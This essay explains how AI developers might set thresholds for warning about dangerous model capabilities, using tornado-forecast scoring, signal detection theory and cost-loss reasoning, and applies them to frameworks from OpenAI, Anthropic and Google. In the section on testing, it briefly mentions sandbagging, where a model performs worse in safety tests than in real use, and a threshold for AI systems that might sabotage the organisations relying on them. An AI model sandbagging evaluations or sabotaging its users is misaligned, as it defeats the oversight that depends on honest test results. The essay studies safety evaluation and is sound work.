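# Thresholds for Warning About Dangerous AI Capabilities Under Uncertainty

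## What a warning threshold is

In early August 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model named Astra, and the first results on cyberattack were strong but not conclusive. On 7 August, without waiting for more tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in its safety rules.

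A warning threshold is the strength of evidence at which a developer who is unsure whether a model is dangerous warns others about it. A developer with a low threshold will warn about many models that turn out to be harmless, while one with a high threshold will fail to warn about some that are harmful. Weather services and doctors who screen for disease have long had to set such thresholds and have tracked the results, but AI developers are new to doing so.

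### Risk, capability and evidence

People who write about AI safety also use the word "threshold" for two other things, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry association of AI developers, sets apart. A risk threshold is a limit on how much danger people will accept, and it normally names both a probability and a size of harm. Aviation regulators set one when they cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They have long records and failures that engineers understand well; AI developers have neither, and the Forum considers risk thresholds hard to apply to AI for now. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm if no one applied safeguards. The Forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.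 Developers mostly work with capability thresholds because they can measure an ability more easily than a risk, at the price of leaving out much of what decides whether harm follows, such as how people will use the model after its release. (Compute thresholds, which count the computation that went into training a model, serve at best as a first filter for deciding which models to examine.)

None of this specifies how sure a developer must be that a model has crossed a capability threshold before it gives a warning. The Forum lists this as an open question. A warning threshold sets the required probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a major AI-assisted attack on the power grid. This is a risk threshold. Analysts conclude that a model able to break into a grid operator's network unaided would push the risk above that limit,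 so they make that ability the capability threshold. A developer then tests a model, and its experts put the probability that the model has this ability at 30 percent. Even if everyone agrees on the risk and capability thresholds, those don't determine whether the developer should warn. A developer with a warning threshold of 20 percent would warn and one with a threshold of 50 percent would not, even if they had the same model, the same test results and the same view of what would be dangerous.

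*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a capability threshold be convenient to measure, correspond closely to a real threat, and be easy to resolve, so that experts who look at the results agree on whether the model exceeds it. It favours settling disagreements while designing the test rather than after running it. This is sound advice, but developers have found it hard to follow. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in February 2026 that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. When experts can't agree on whether a model exceeds a threshold, someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

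### Hits, misses and false alarms

For a weather service, the hazard is a storm that would strike a stretch of coast tomorrow. The evidence is anything that helps predict whether it will, such as satellite pictures, pressure readings and the output of a forecasting program. A warning is a statement that the hazard is or may be present, issued so that people can act before anyone is certain. Because the forecaster has only the evidence to go on, either decision, to warn or not to warn, can turn out to be right or wrong. The same four outcomes apply to a developer with a set of test results.

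| Outcome | Storm | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | The service warns and the storm strikes | The developer warns about a model that has the dangerous capability |
| Miss | The service is silent and the storm strikes | The developer is silent about a model that has the capability |
| False alarm | The service warns and the storm stays out at sea | The developer warns about a model that lacks the capability |
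| Correct silence | The service is silent and no storm comes | The developer is silent about a model that lacks the capability |

In the right-hand column the hazard is the capability itself, so a warning about a model that can break into hardened systems is a hit even if nobody ever uses the model to do so. On 1 September, twenty-five days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further tests had led the company to judge that the model did meet the Critical threshold. By that judgment, the August warning was a hit.

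A miss can lead to decisions with serious consequences for safety, as Gekker and colleagues observe. A test that is too strict holds back useful models needlessly, and the testers may lose credibility before a real danger appears. With the same evidence, a developer that lowers its warning threshold to avoid misses will get at least as many false alarms as before, so it needs better evidence to reduce both kinds of error.

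### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Much of the evidence comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do some harmful thing, or a harmless stand-in for it. Gekker and colleagues design such a test by starting from the decision that depends on it. In their running example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system, and worries that critical infrastructure might be attacked by software developers who work inside it and have no security training. These developers can already program, and as insiders they have little need to scout the target from outside. But they would lack the skill to move from one machine to the next within the network, so the official tests whether the AI system has that skill. One possible capability threshold is the ability to write malicious code that moves between machines in this way and, with high probability,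 escapes standard security products.

The evidence gets weaker when testers turn an ability into a task. For example, to test whether a model can discover security flaws, testers might give it a program that contains a flaw and hide a piece of text that the model can reach only by exploiting that flaw. The model solves the task by submitting the text. If the flaw appeared in the model's training data, the model may reproduce a solution from memory. If the flaw is more recent but public, the model can look it up online. The testers can cut off the internet, but the test then resembles a real attack less, because real attackers have the internet. Each version of the test measures something, but not exactly the ability to find new flaws in real-world software.

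A second difficulty is elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, computing time or further training. A model may fail at a task on a single plain request but manage it with better tools or ten attempts. Anthropic conceded in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or generating several answers and keeping the best, although it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may show only that the testers gave up early, so weak elicitation biases results toward underestimating the model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for conservative tests because other people may put far more work into drawing out a capability than Google did. It makes an exception for AI research, where Google does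 not expect anyone to try much harder than it does. A model may also perform differently in a safety test than in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. For that case, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) proposes either eliciting the model's abilities in a way that overcomes the problem or using a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

Some tests measure people's performance with a model rather than the model alone. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with the model than with a stated alternative, and its size depends heavily on that alternative. In an invented example, 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with textbooks, 25 with internet search and 40 with the model. The uplift is 30 percentage points over textbooks but 15 over search. Developers choose different baselines. When OpenAI assesses how much a model helps novices make known biological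 or chemical threats, its baseline is the tools available in 2021. In its threshold for novel biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. An older baseline makes it easier for a new model to count as dangerous, because the baseline includes less of the help that people can now get elsewhere.

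Developers test many of the same domains. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, meaning the automation of AI research. Its concern is severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Google tracks the same domains, plus nuclear and radiological weapons and large-scale manipulation. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, but no separate threshold for cyberattack. Automated AI research injures nobody directly, but it is a concern because new capabilities might arrive faster than a company's oversight could identify and contain the risks.

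### What follows when a model crosses the line

A safety framework is a developer's published account of which capabilities it looks for and what it will do if it finds them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels in each domain, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs security controls during development and, in the weapons and cyber domains, safeguards against misuse before release. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified them. Version 3.1 of Google's framework is built around Critical Capability Levels, with alert thresholds to signal that a model may soon reach one. Once a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google may release it only after judging that protections have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level and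 that the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are adequately secured. For each capability threshold, version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, from July 2026, lists what the company plans to do regardless of what others do and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

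In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels. The company was still using the old labels on 5 November, when it rated a model built for security research Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Later that month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and again before it goes to customers.

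The same finding has different consequences at different companies. On paper, a Critical rating at OpenAI can stop development, while Anthropic promises delay only in certain circumstances, for instance when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. A company that stands to lose more by declaring that a model has crossed a capability threshold has a stronger motive to ask for more evidence first, so a framework with strict safeguard requirements may encourage a high warning threshold.

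### Where the storm comparison fails

A storm warning lapses once the storm has hit or missed the coast, but a dangerous capability lasts as long as copies of the model exist, and better tools may bring out more of it later. A developer that warns six months late is therefore still right, though the warning is less useful, and a mistaken warning does not expire on its own. Developers may even warn before the model exists. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers acceleration that the company observes or expects, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company declared the threshold met based on future models.

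Capability warnings are also harder to check afterward than storm warnings, because a storm's arrival is plain to see. A capability threshold describes what a model could contribute to if nobody applied safeguards, and a developer that takes its own warning seriously will apply them. If no attack follows, the warning may have been a false alarm, or it may have been correct and the safeguards worked. Nobody will let a novice finish making a pathogen to find out. Cyberattack is a partial exception, because testers can let a model look for real flaws and then have them repaired. OpenAI said that its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity, CNA reported. Such a result is close to direct observation of the danger, but finding nothing doesn't show that a model lacks the ability, since it may have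 needed another week and a better prompt.

Unlike a weather service, an AI developer creates the hazard it warns about and hopes to earn money from it. The developer also chooses the tests and decides what the results mean. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can approve or reject, with oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination on risk. A warning may cost the company months of sales, but it may also work as advertising, since a model too dangerous for general release is presumably very capable. Because these incentives can favour either warning or silence, outsiders cannot assume that either one simply reflects the evidence.

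The developer can also change the threshold. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, saying the change was meant to track the threat better. OpenAI started its rewrite when Astra was already close to the top level. Both may have had good reasons, but a developer that changes a threshold as a model approaches it should explain why.

Unlike a storm forecaster, who can only tell people to take shelter, the maker of a model can reduce the hazard. A capability warning is therefore partly an instruction to the company that issues it. In the August announcement, OpenAI also said that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

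## Hit rates, false alarms and rare events

We can score a warning system by counting its hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences, but a badly chosen score can rank a useless system above a useful one. Meteorologists argued about this as early as 1884, after Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of a tornado forecasting experiment. From March to May of that year he stated, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, sorts the 2,803 forecasts into the four outcomes.

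| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley judged himself by the share of his forecasts that came true, which was 2,708 of 2,803, or 96.6 percent. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out a "serious fallacy" in this. Someone with no forecasting skill who predicted "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2 percent. That person would have made 51 mistakes to Finley's 95, but would have missed every tornado. Accuracy treats a missed tornado and a false alarm as equally bad, and when the hazard is rare, almost all the correct forecasts it counts are forecasts that nothing would happen.

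Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, points out that Finley could also have raised his accuracy by tossing a coin whenever he meant to forecast a tornado and issuing the forecast only on heads. He would have caught about 14 tornadoes instead of 28, but his accuracy would have risen to 97.4 percent.

Four other scores are more informative.

| Score | Formula | Finley's result |
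|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | hits ÷ (hits + misses) | 28 ÷ 51 = 55% |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences) | 72 ÷ 2,752 = 2.6% |
| False-alarm ratio | false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms) | 72 ÷ 100 = 72% |
| Critical success index | hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms) | 28 ÷ 123 = 23% |

The false-alarm rate and the false-alarm ratio have confusingly similar names and the same numerator. The rate is the share of tornado-free occasions on which Finley warned (2.6 percent), and the ratio is the share of his warnings that proved wrong (72 percent). Both figures describe the same 72 false alarms, so readers need to know what a "false-alarm" figure was divided by.

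Gilbert proposed the critical success index under another name. It ignores correct forecasts of no tornado, so someone who never forecasts a tornado scores zero. Gilbert also saw that the index tends to be higher for common events than for rare ones, whatever the forecaster's skill, so he worked out how many hits luck alone would produce. About two of 100 tornado forecasts made at random over the 2,803 occasions would be hits, whereas Finley had 28. The philosopher C. S. Peirce suggested subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, which gives Finley 0.52 out of a possible 1. Forecasters who always warn or never warn score zero on Peirce's measure.

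All these figures depend on tornadoes being seen and reported. Finley relied on about 800 reporting stations and admitted that they could not cover the territory, so a few of his false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported.

### Two distributions and a cut-off

With the same weather maps, Finley could have caught more tornadoes or raised fewer false alarms by changing how readily he warned, but he could not have done both. Signal detection theory, which researchers in radio communications, medical imaging and psychology also use, explains this trade-off.

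Suppose a forecaster summarizes everything known about a storm in one number, which is higher when a tornado seems more likely. Storms that produce tornadoes will mostly have high numbers, and the others will mostly have low ones. But some storms with low numbers produce tornadoes and some with high numbers don't, so a graph of the numbers shows two overlapping humps, one for each group.

The simplest version of the theory assumes that both humps are bell curves of the same width. The distance between their centres, written d′, measures how well the evidence separates tornadoes from harmless storms. It is counted in standard deviations, the usual unit of a bell curve's width. When d′ is zero, the humps coincide and the evidence is worthless.

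The forecaster then picks a cut-off and warns whenever the number is above it. The hit rate is the share of the tornado hump above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the harmless hump above it. In the invented example below, the harmless cases centre on 0 and the dangerous ones on 2 or 3.

| Distance between centres | Cut-off | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
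| 2 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 93% | 7% |

With the distance between the humps fixed at 2, lowering the cut-off brings more hits and more false alarms. The forecaster gets a 93 percent hit rate with a 7 percent false-alarm rate only in the last row, where better evidence has moved the humps further apart.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case has stronger evidence than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 50 percent for guesswork, 92 percent at a distance of 2 and 98 percent at a distance of 3. Because the area does not depend on any particular cut-off, it is useful for comparing two tests whose users differ in how readily they warn.

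For an AI developer, the number might be a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. Better elicitation should raise scores much more for models that have the ability than for models that lack it, which moves the two groups' scores further apart. Test answers that have leaked into the training data bring them closer together.

In practice, developers combine many test results with expert judgement and may never write down a cut-off. Tornado forecasters don't write one down either, but with enough warnings on record, an outsider can still tell when their cut-off has changed.

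### American tornado warnings before and after 2012

Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, applied this analysis to 31 years of warnings in the United States, updating work that Brooks had published in 2004. The share of tornadoes that the National Weather Service warned of before they touched down rose from 26 percent in 1986 to 72 percent in 2003. Brooks and Correia attribute the rise to two changes. In the early 1990s, the evidence became better at distinguishing storms that would produce tornadoes from those that would not, most likely because the service installed new Doppler radars, and it improved again in the early 2000s. In the late 1990s, the evidence stayed about as good as before, but forecasters became readier to warn. This lower threshold greatly increased detections but barely changed the false-alarm ratio,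 which was already high because storms without tornadoes far outnumber storms with them.

In 2012 the threshold for issuing tornado warnings rose. The share of tornadoes with a warning before touchdown fell from 70 percent in 2011 to 63 percent in 2012, and averaged about 50 percent from 2013 to 2016. False alarms also fell. When a warning did come before touchdown, the average notice was 15.6 minutes over 2012–16, down from 18.8 minutes over 1986–2011.

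*How to improve tornado warnings at the National Weather Service* gives averages for the periods before and after the change, though it calls the false-alarm ratio a "rate". Its detection figures for the later period are higher than Brooks and Correia's, presumably because the service's official measure gives partial credit for warnings issued when the tornado is already on the ground. The table shows these averages alongside the service's current goals, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

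| | Hit rate | False-alarm ratio | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 73.3% | 74.2% | 24% |
| After the change | 59.2% | 70.2% | 25% |
| Current goals | at least 72% | at most 71% | 26% |

The critical success index hardly changed, even though the National Weather Service went from missing about a quarter of tornadoes to missing two-fifths. The earlier record meets today's detection goal but not the false-alarm goal, and the later record does the reverse. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, found that the service met its false-alarm goal in nine of the last twelve years and consistently missed its detection goal. Forecasters can reach either goal by moving the warning threshold, but to reach both they need somewhat better evidence than they had in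 either period. In 2005, when the service was missing its false-alarm target, it likewise explained that with the technology of the time a higher hit rate brought a higher false-alarm ratio.

Detection fell by 14 points and the false-alarm ratio by only 4, but the ratio understates how much false alarms fell. If each detected tornado had its own warning, the earlier figures imply about 211 false alarms for every 100 tornadoes and the later figures about 140. That is a third fewer, or five false alarms avoided for each extra tornado missed. Whether this was a good exchange depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Mike Smith Enterprises Blog's *National Weather Service Versus Tornadoes* (2022), which quotes Commerce Department figures showing a similar drop in detection, describes it as terrible.

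Brooks and Correia give several reasons to doubt that forecasters became less skilled or that tornadoes became harder to predict. The mix of strong and weak tornadoes was nearly the same in both periods, and the small difference explains less than a tenth of the fall in detection. Tornadoes are harder to forecast in years with few large outbreaks, but that should increase both misses and false alarms, and false alarms fell. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, where nobody had been pressing for fewer false alarms, show little or no change in 2012.

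The usual length of a warning changed as well as the threshold, dropping from 45 minutes to 30, which left less time for a tornado to occur while a warning was in effect. Brooks and Correia estimated that a higher threshold alone should have lowered the hit rate by about twice as many percentage points as the false-alarm ratio. In the averages above, the hit rate fell by three and a half times as many, and the shorter warnings may account for some of the difference. The drop was also concentrated among weak tornadoes, which do the least damage but make up most of the total, so people lost less protection than the fall in the hit rate suggests.

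Forecasters began to demand more evidence even though no national policy required it. In May 2011 a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, and the official inquiries that followed called for fewer false alarms. In a student project, *NWS Tornado Warnings*, Kennedy, Brooks and Correia found that the change appeared first in the National Weather Service's Central region, which includes Joplin, and reached the Southern and Eastern regions a year later. Forecasters seem to have changed their view of which mistake was worse and acted on it within a year. An embarrassing false alarm could lead staff at an AI company to make a similar change without anyone editing the safety framework.

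### When the danger is rare

Finley warned of a tornado on fewer than 3 percent of the occasions when none occurred, yet nearly three-quarters of his warnings were wrong because tornadoes are rare. Warnings about dangerous AI models have the same problem if most of the models that developers test are harmless.

In a hypothetical example, developers test 1,000 models, of which 50, or 5 percent, are dangerous. Their test has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, so it flags 45 of the 50 dangerous models and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Of the 140 flagged models, 45, or 32 percent, are dangerous.

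The general formula is a form of Bayes' theorem. With H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate and p for the base rate,

share of flags that are right = (H × p) ÷ (H × p + F × (1 − p)).

With the numbers above, this is 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.095), or 0.32. People easily mistake the 90 percent hit rate for the probability that a flagged model is dangerous. For this test, the two would be equal only if half of all models were dangerous.

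| Base rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 90% |

Two organizations can therefore use the same test equally well and still differ greatly in how often their flags are right. A company that tests only its most capable models will probably see a higher base rate than a regulator that tests everything on the market, so a larger share of its flags will be right. The base rate also changes over time. If dangerous abilities become more common as models improve, a test that produced mostly false alarms in one year may produce mostly hits three years later, even if the test stays the same. The early false alarms would then be a poor reason to ignore later flags.

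When the danger is rare, raising the hit rate does little to increase the share of a developer's flags that are correct. In the example, a perfect hit rate would raise that share only from 32 to 34 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 to 5 percent would raise it to 49 percent. For nine flags in ten to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about half of 1 percent.

A test can be useful even if most of its flags are wrong. By Finley's measure, this test does worse than never flagging anything, because it is right about 900 of the 1,000 models and a developer that flagged none would be right about 950. But that developer would miss all 50 dangerous models, while the test misses five. A flag raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 5 percent to 32 percent, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 0.6 percent. A developer with a warning threshold of 20 percent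 would have good reason to warn about each of the 140 flagged models, even knowing that most of those warnings would be wrong.

### How little a short record proves

The tornado figures are reliable because they are based on so many tornadoes and warnings. Bewley and colleagues give an average of about 1,400 tornadoes a year in the United States, and NOAA's *Severe weather warnings tornadoes* reports about 2,900 warnings a year. By contrast, AI developers have so far declared only a handful of models dangerous.

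Suppose a developer has tested five models that everyone now agrees were dangerous, and it warned about all five. Its observed miss rate is zero, but its true miss rate could be much higher. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching one dangerous model is 1 − m, and the chance of catching five in a row is (1 − m)⁵. With a miss rate of 45 percent, the developer would still catch all five about one time in twenty, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. At 95 percent confidence, then, the true miss rate could be as high as 45 percent.

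| Dangerous models, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

OpenAI's August warning about Astra, which its own later tests bore out, belongs in the first row.

The upper limit is not the most likely value. For a single best guess from a small sample, Stephenson recommends adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss before dividing. Five out of five then becomes six out of seven, a hit rate of 86 percent. For Finley's 51 tornadoes, the correction only lowers the hit rate from 54.9 to 54.7 percent. His hit rate is still quite uncertain with 51 cases, and a standard 95 percent interval runs from about 41 to 69 percent.

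These calculations assume that the cases are independent, but dangerous models may not be. Five successive versions of one model, tested by the same team on the same tasks, are closer to one case than to five, because a flaw in the tests that hides an ability in one version will probably hide it in the next. One remedy is to pool the records of several companies, or of biological and cyber tests. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, recommends giving confidence intervals with every score but cautions that pooling can mask variation between samples. For example, a pooled hit rate of 80 percent could come from one company that catches every dangerous model and another that catches very few.

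The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a developer flagged three models and all three flags were wrong, that would not show that its threshold is too low, particularly if dangerous models are so rare that most flags would be wrong even at a well-chosen threshold.

### Counting the silences

Finley could count his correct negatives because he forecast yes or no for every district and period. Forecasters today issue warnings, but no one logs each decision not to issue one. A quiet afternoon in Kansas could therefore count as one correct negative, or as several hundred if each county and hour is counted separately.

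The choice has a large effect on some scores. Suppose Finley had divided his districts and periods more finely and so recorded ten times as many correct silences, with the same hits, misses and false alarms. His accuracy would have risen from 96.6 to 99.6 percent, and his false-alarm rate would have dropped from 2.6 to 0.3 percent. The distance between the two humps, calculated from his hit rate and false-alarm rate, would have grown from 2.1 to 2.9, as if his evidence were much better. His hit rate, false-alarm ratio and critical success index would not have changed, because none of them depends on the number of correct silences. This is why weather services mostly report those scores.

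Researchers who need the missing count of correct silences (no warning and no event) have to decide which ones to include. Stumpf, Karstens and Rothfusz, in *Probabilistic Hazard Information (PHI)*, divide the map into one-kilometre squares and the day into minutes. They leave out squares where the radar shows no storm, because correct silences would otherwise far outnumber all other outcomes. Brooks and Correia assume that one in ten of the situations that forecasters seriously consider produces a tornado. They call the value arbitrary, and say that a different one would change the size of their results but not the direction. A critic could reasonably object that if better radar made some hard decisions easy over the years, part of the apparent shift in threshold may come from a change in the mix of cases. Their account of 2012 still holds up fairly well, because a comparison of hit rates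 with false-alarm ratios, which needs no count of silences, points to the same shift.

Scores that leave out correct silences have a different weakness: a forecaster can improve them by warning more vaguely. Under the Weather Service's rules, a warning counts as a success if a single tornado occurs anywhere inside the warned area, and Stumpf and colleagues point out that larger and longer warnings therefore tend to score better. A developer could also improve its score by making its flags vaguer. The warning "This model may assist with cyberattacks" is much more likely to prove right than a statement that the model can break into a hardened network unaided, but it is much less useful to the people who run the network.

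For AI models, it isn't even clear how to count the cases in which a developer gave no warning. A developer that tests a model for biological, chemical and cyber dangers and flags none of them could count one case or three, and more if it retests after each round of training. It is also unclear which models to include. Giving no warning about a small model that can barely write a working program takes no skill, just as it takes no skill to forecast a day without tornadoes under a clear sky. If a developer includes a hundred such models, its false-alarm rate will look very low.

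## Choosing the threshold from the costs of error

Whether American forecasters were right to accept one more missed tornado in exchange for five fewer false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Meteorologists and doctors have a simple rule for using those harms to set a threshold.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a town council must decide each winter evening whether to grit its roads. Gritting costs C. If the council does not grit and ice forms, the accidents cost L. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives the best policy by considering only the occasions on which the hazard has the same probability, q. A council that grits on all of these evenings pays C each time. One that never grits pays L on a share q of them and nothing on the rest, which averages qL. Gritting is therefore cheaper when C is less than qL, that is, when

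q > C ÷ L.

Richardson cites a ratio of 0.125 for road gritting, so a council should grit once the chance of ice passes one in eight, even though the roads will usually stay clear. Ratios in other trades are often lower, such as 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft carries. In 1977, Murphy put the ratio for orchard owners at 0.02 to 0.05. The model goes back at least to a 1922 paper by the meteorologist Anders Ångström.

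The same forecast can be valuable to one person and useless to another. Tornadoes followed 28 percent of Finley's tornado forecasts and 0.9 percent of his other forecasts, so his advice was worth following for anyone whose ratio of cost to loss lay between those two figures. People with a higher ratio would have done better to ignore him, and people with a lower one to take precautions every day. (This counts a tornado anywhere in a district as a loss, though it would miss most of the farms there.)

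Doctors use a version of the rule. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds harm ÷ (harm + benefit), where the harm is from treating a healthy patient and the benefit is from treating a sick one. This equals C ÷ L, because a needless precaution wastes C (the harm) and a needed one saves L − C (the benefit). *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extended the rule to cover when to order a test.

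For an AI developer, C includes lost sales, extra security and whatever users lose while they wait. L is harder to estimate. A model with a dangerous ability may never contribute to an attack, so L has to be an average over the possible outcomes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model with a certain hacking ability has a 1 in 100 chance of contributing to an attack that does $200 billion of damage, and that a warning would prevent the attack. L is then $2 billion. If the warning costs $100 million, the developer should warn when the probability that the model has the ability exceeds 5 percent. If the warning would prevent only half of the expected damage, the threshold doubles to 10 percent.

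People may also ignore a warning. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add to the model a compliance rate, the probability that someone acts on a warning. In their formula, people who ignore a warning neither incur C nor avoid L, so imperfect compliance does not by itself change the threshold. A developer, however, may lose sales over a public warning whether or not network operators respond. If few operators would respond, the developer needs a higher probability to justify the same cost.

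The rule assumes that stated probabilities are reliable and that the person deciding cares only about long-run average expense. A council grits its roads many times a year, but a developer might face a catastrophic danger only once, and society might not recover from a mistake. Richardson deals with this by replacing money with utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to that person. If a loss of 100 would be ruinous, it matters more than fifty times as much as a loss of 2, so the threshold falls. The rule still holds, but L becomes even harder to estimate.

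### How strong the evidence must be

Developers start with test results rather than a probability, so the rule is more useful when restated in terms of evidence. The likelihood ratio of a test result is how many times more likely the result is if the model is dangerous than if it is harmless. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the model is dangerous, a ratio below 1 is evidence that it is harmless, and a ratio of 1 is uninformative.

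By Bayes' theorem, the odds of danger after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Combining this with the cost-loss rule, and writing p for the base rate, a developer should warn when

likelihood ratio > (C ÷ (L − C)) × ((1 − p) ÷ p).

The first factor compares the costs of the two errors. A false alarm costs C. A miss costs L but avoids the C that a warning would have cost, so its net cost is L − C. The second factor is the odds, before any test, that the model is harmless.

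In a hypothetical case, a warning costs 2, an unwarned danger costs 100, and 5 percent of comparable models are dangerous. The first factor is 2 ÷ 98, or about 0.02, and the second is 95 ÷ 5, or 19, so the likelihood ratio must exceed about 0.39 to justify a warning. Uninformative evidence has a ratio of 1, so warning is the default, as the base rate of 5 percent is already above the threshold of 2 percent. Only reassuring evidence with a likelihood ratio below about 0.39 justifies not warning.

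The table shows how the required ratio changes with the base rate and the cost of warning, with L still at 100.

| Base rate | Ratio needed if a warning costs 2 | Ratio needed if a warning costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 11 |
| 5% | 0.39 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.44 |

Some tests miss so many dangerous models that a pass doesn't justify silence. If a test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11, and the developer in the invented case can stay silent. If weak elicitation cuts the share of dangerous models flagged to 60 percent, the ratio rises to 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 0.44, and the developer should warn even though the model passed.

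The rule also gives a cut-off for the two humps described earlier. The likelihood ratio at any score is the height of the dangerous hump divided by the height of the harmless one. With the centres 2 apart, a ratio of 0.39 corresponds to a cut-off of about 0.53, which catches 93 percent of dangerous models and flags 30 percent of harmless ones. If a warning cost 10 instead of 2, the best cut-off would be about 1.37, which would catch 73 percent of dangerous models and flag 8 percent of harmless ones.

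An outsider can infer from a developer's threshold how it weighs the two losses. A developer that warns at a probability of 20 percent is acting as if the expected loss from failing to warn of a real capability were five times the loss caused by the warning, and one that waits for 50 percent is acting as if it were only twice as large. When the capability could contribute to thousands of deaths, waiting for 50 percent is hard to defend unless misuse is very unlikely or a warning would do little to prevent it.

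### When another test is worth the delay

A developer can also put off the decision and run another test. Pauker and Kassirer worked out when a doctor should test before deciding whether to treat, given how reliable and how risky the test is. If the probability of disease is below a "testing threshold", the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above a higher "test-treatment threshold", the doctor should treat at once. The test is worth its risks only between the two thresholds, where its result could change what the doctor does.

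For an AI developer, the main cost of a test is delay. In the invented case, with a base rate of 5 percent, warning at once costs 2. Suppose the developer first runs a test with a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, and warns only if the test flags the model. It will warn 14 percent of the time, which adds 0.28 to the expected cost, and miss a dangerous model 0.5 percent of the time, which adds 0.50. The total of 0.78 is 1.22 less than the cost of warning at once, so the test is worth running if the delay costs less than 1.22.

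| Cost of the delay | Stay silent without testing if the probability is below | Warn without testing if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 15.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| 1.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

If the probability of danger before a test is above 15.5 percent, even a free and instant test has no use, because a pass would leave the probability above the 2 percent threshold and the developer would warn anyway. A developer that asks for one more test should therefore be able to name a result that would change its decision.

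The harm from delaying a warning to run tests depends on who has access to the model. A model that a few researchers use on an isolated network can do little harm during two weeks of testing. A model already on sale may be helping attackers in the meantime, and the expected harm from waiting rises with the probability that the model is dangerous. A developer can also warn first and test afterward, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. People are then protected during the tests, but a false warning stays in place until the tests are finished.

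### Fixing one error rate

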